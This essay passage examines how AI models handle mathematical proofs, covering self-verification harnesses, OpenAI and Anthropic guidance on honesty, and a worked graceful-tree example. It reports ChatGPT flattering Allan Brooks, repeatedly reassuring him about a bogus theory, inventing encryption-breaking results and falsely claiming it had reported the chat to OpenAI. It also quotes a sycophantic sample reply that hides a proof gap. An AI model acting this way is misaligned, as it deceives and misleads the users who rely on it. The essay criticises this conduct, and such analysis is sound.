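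This may be partly a matter of design, since a developer can tell a harness to submit its best attempt whatever happens. A model can also contain useful information about its own reliability and not act on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models questions with four possible answers, then showed each model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The study presents evidence that a model's confidence affects what it does. That is encouraging, but choosing one of four answers is much simpler than judging a 20-page proof, where one bad step among hundreds is enough to ruin the result.

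A separate verifier seems to help. Jiang and colleagues' harness uses one. After about 27 hours of a continued run on a probability problem from First Proof's June round, the verifier had accepted 4,102 intermediate statements, but the harness still recorded the answer as partial. On the October problems, the harness accepted proofs of nine and left one unsolved, a question about geodesic boundaries that ProofCouncil also failed. No expert has graded the nine proofs, so they are less certain than the harness's report that it left one problem unsolved.

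When Jiang and colleagues let the agents judge their own work, the harness marked seven of the June problems as solved. A fresh verifier then found a fault in the random heat flow solution, reducing the total to six.

Requests to prove false statements are a harder test because the model has to contradict the user. The BrokenMath study and the test on random conjectures suggest that the wording of the prompt matters a lot. Users are most at risk of getting a false proof when they ask only for a finished proof and say they already know the theorem is true.

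### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's guidance, the Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked possible replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Later versions also tell models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. In its explanation of hallucination, OpenAI likewise wrote that "errors are worse than abstentions" and described abstaining as part of humility, one of the company's core values.

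The ranking places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one. Whether this counts against a partial attempt depends on what the hedge covers. "Here is a proof, though I may have made a mistake" is a hedged wrong answer if the proof fails, and the warning doesn't help the reader find the error. "I can prove this for paths but not for all trees" is a right answer to a smaller question. A model that follows the guidance should therefore narrow its claim, not just attach a general warning to a full proof.

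In the January 2026 version of its constitution, the guidance it writes for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be truthful, to express no more and no less confidence than the evidence supports, and to avoid flattery. Claude should be diplomatic when telling people unwelcome things, but not dishonest for the sake of diplomacy. When it helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. For an open problem, this would rule out using the words "standard arguments" to hide a missing step in a proof.

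The guidance is good, but getting models to follow it is hard because many of the tests developers use to train and compare them reward a lucky guess and give no credit for an honest blank. A company that wants its guidance to work should score an honest blank above a wrong answer. Users can help a little by asking the model for the weakest step in its proof and saying that an incomplete answer is acceptable.

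### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain π. Over the next three weeks he talked with the chatbot for about 300 hours and came to believe they had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported this in The New York Times that August, using the full transcript. Brooks may well be the man Paul Ginsparg mentioned to Singh.

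The trouble began when Brooks vaguely suggested that mathematicians were describing a four-dimensional world in two dimensions, and ChatGPT praised the idea as a deep insight. It would have been better to ask what he meant and point out that mathematicians already have ways to describe quantities that change over time, such as functions and differential equations. ChatGPT could then have asked for one calculation that his idea would change. Brooks could have enjoyed that conversation just as much, and it would have given him a way to test the idea.

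Brooks and ChatGPT then developed a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers emerge over time. ChatGPT told him that the theory could break widely used encryption and described simulations in which it had done so. This claim was easy to test. A friend could have encrypted a short message with ordinary software and kept the key, and Brooks could have tried to recover the message with the new method. ChatGPT should have proposed a test like this before discussing the consequences. Instead, it encouraged Brooks to warn the authorities, and he wrote to security agencies and experts, almost none of whom answered.

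Brooks had doubts throughout and asked the chatbot more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, but it kept reassuring him. It should have told him that its opinion was worth very little because it had helped to build the theory. It could also have helped him write a one-page summary without praise and suggested that he show it to a mathematician or to a different model in a new chat.

Brooks eventually did something similar. He described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly not real. When he then confronted ChatGPT, it admitted this too. Starting a new conversation probably mattered more than switching to another company's model. When Hill and Freedman had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue parts of the original conversation, their replies were also encouraging. A model given a long, enthusiastic conversation tends to continue in the same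 tone.

Near the end, ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, found that ChatGPT had no way to do this. A user in distress needs accurate information about what the chatbot can do, as well as accurate mathematics.

The models of 2025 were worse at mathematics than today's, and newer ones may flatter users less. But the same mistake could be more dangerous coming from a stronger model. Chronoarithmics was vague enough for a mathematician to dismiss quickly, whereas a current model might give a mistaken user 40 pages of precise definitions and mostly correct lemmas.

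### A poor reply and a good one

Suppose a user thinks that the graceful tree conjecture follows by induction, a method that builds the result for larger trees from the result for smaller ones. The idea is to remove a leaf, number the smaller tree and then put the leaf back. The user asks the model to complete the proof and write it up for a professor. A poor reply might read like this:

> What a brilliant instinct! Take any tree with n points and remove a leaf. By induction, the smaller tree has a graceful numbering. By a standard symmetry argument, we may assume that the leaf's neighbour has the number 0. Now put the leaf back and number it n − 1. This creates the difference n − 1 and leaves the others unchanged, which proves the conjecture. You have solved a problem that defeated experts for decades. Shall I format this for a journal and draft your email to the professor?

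The error is in the sentence about symmetry. Subtracting every number from the largest one is a real symmetry, since it leaves all the differences the same, but it only swaps 0 with the largest number and cannot move 0 to whichever point the proof needs. The reply presents the hardest step as routine, as the systems in First Proof often did, and then encourages the user to involve somebody else.

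A good reply to the same request might be:

> I can't prove the full conjecture. As far as I know it was still open in autumn 2026, but I suggest searching for newer results. Mathematicians have proved it for trees with at most four leaves, among other cases. Your induction works whenever the removed leaf's neighbour can have the number 0, which is enough to prove the conjecture for points in a row, an old result. The weakest step is the assumption that the neighbour can always have the number 0, which I think is false. My example has five points a, b, c, d, e in a row and a sixth point, f, joined to d. I found no graceful numbering that gives c the number 0, so the induction can't add a leaf at c. Removing a different leaf might help, but I can't show that every tree has a suitable one. I suggest checking my example before you contact anyone. A short program can try all 120 numberings of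 the six points that give c the number 0. If none is graceful, your argument is not a proof, and I wouldn't send it to the professor as one.

The claim about points in a row is easy to confirm. Suppose n points in a row have a graceful numbering with 0 at one end. Adding a new point next to that end and numbering it n creates the new difference n. Subtracting every number from n then gives the new end the number 0, so the step can be repeated.

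The user can check the six-point example by hand too. A difference of 5 can only come from 0 and 5, so if c is 0, either b or d must be 5. That leaves 48 numberings, and each repeats a difference. With b = 5, d = 2, a = 1, e = 3 and f = 4, for instance, the differences are 4, 5, 2, 1 and 2.

The good reply is less exciting, and some users will be disappointed or ask another chatbot. It still takes the idea seriously, because it shows exactly where the induction works and leaves the user with a real question about which leaf to remove. If the model is wrong about the six-point tree, the program will find a graceful numbering with 0 at c, and the user will discover the mistake without taking up the professor's time.
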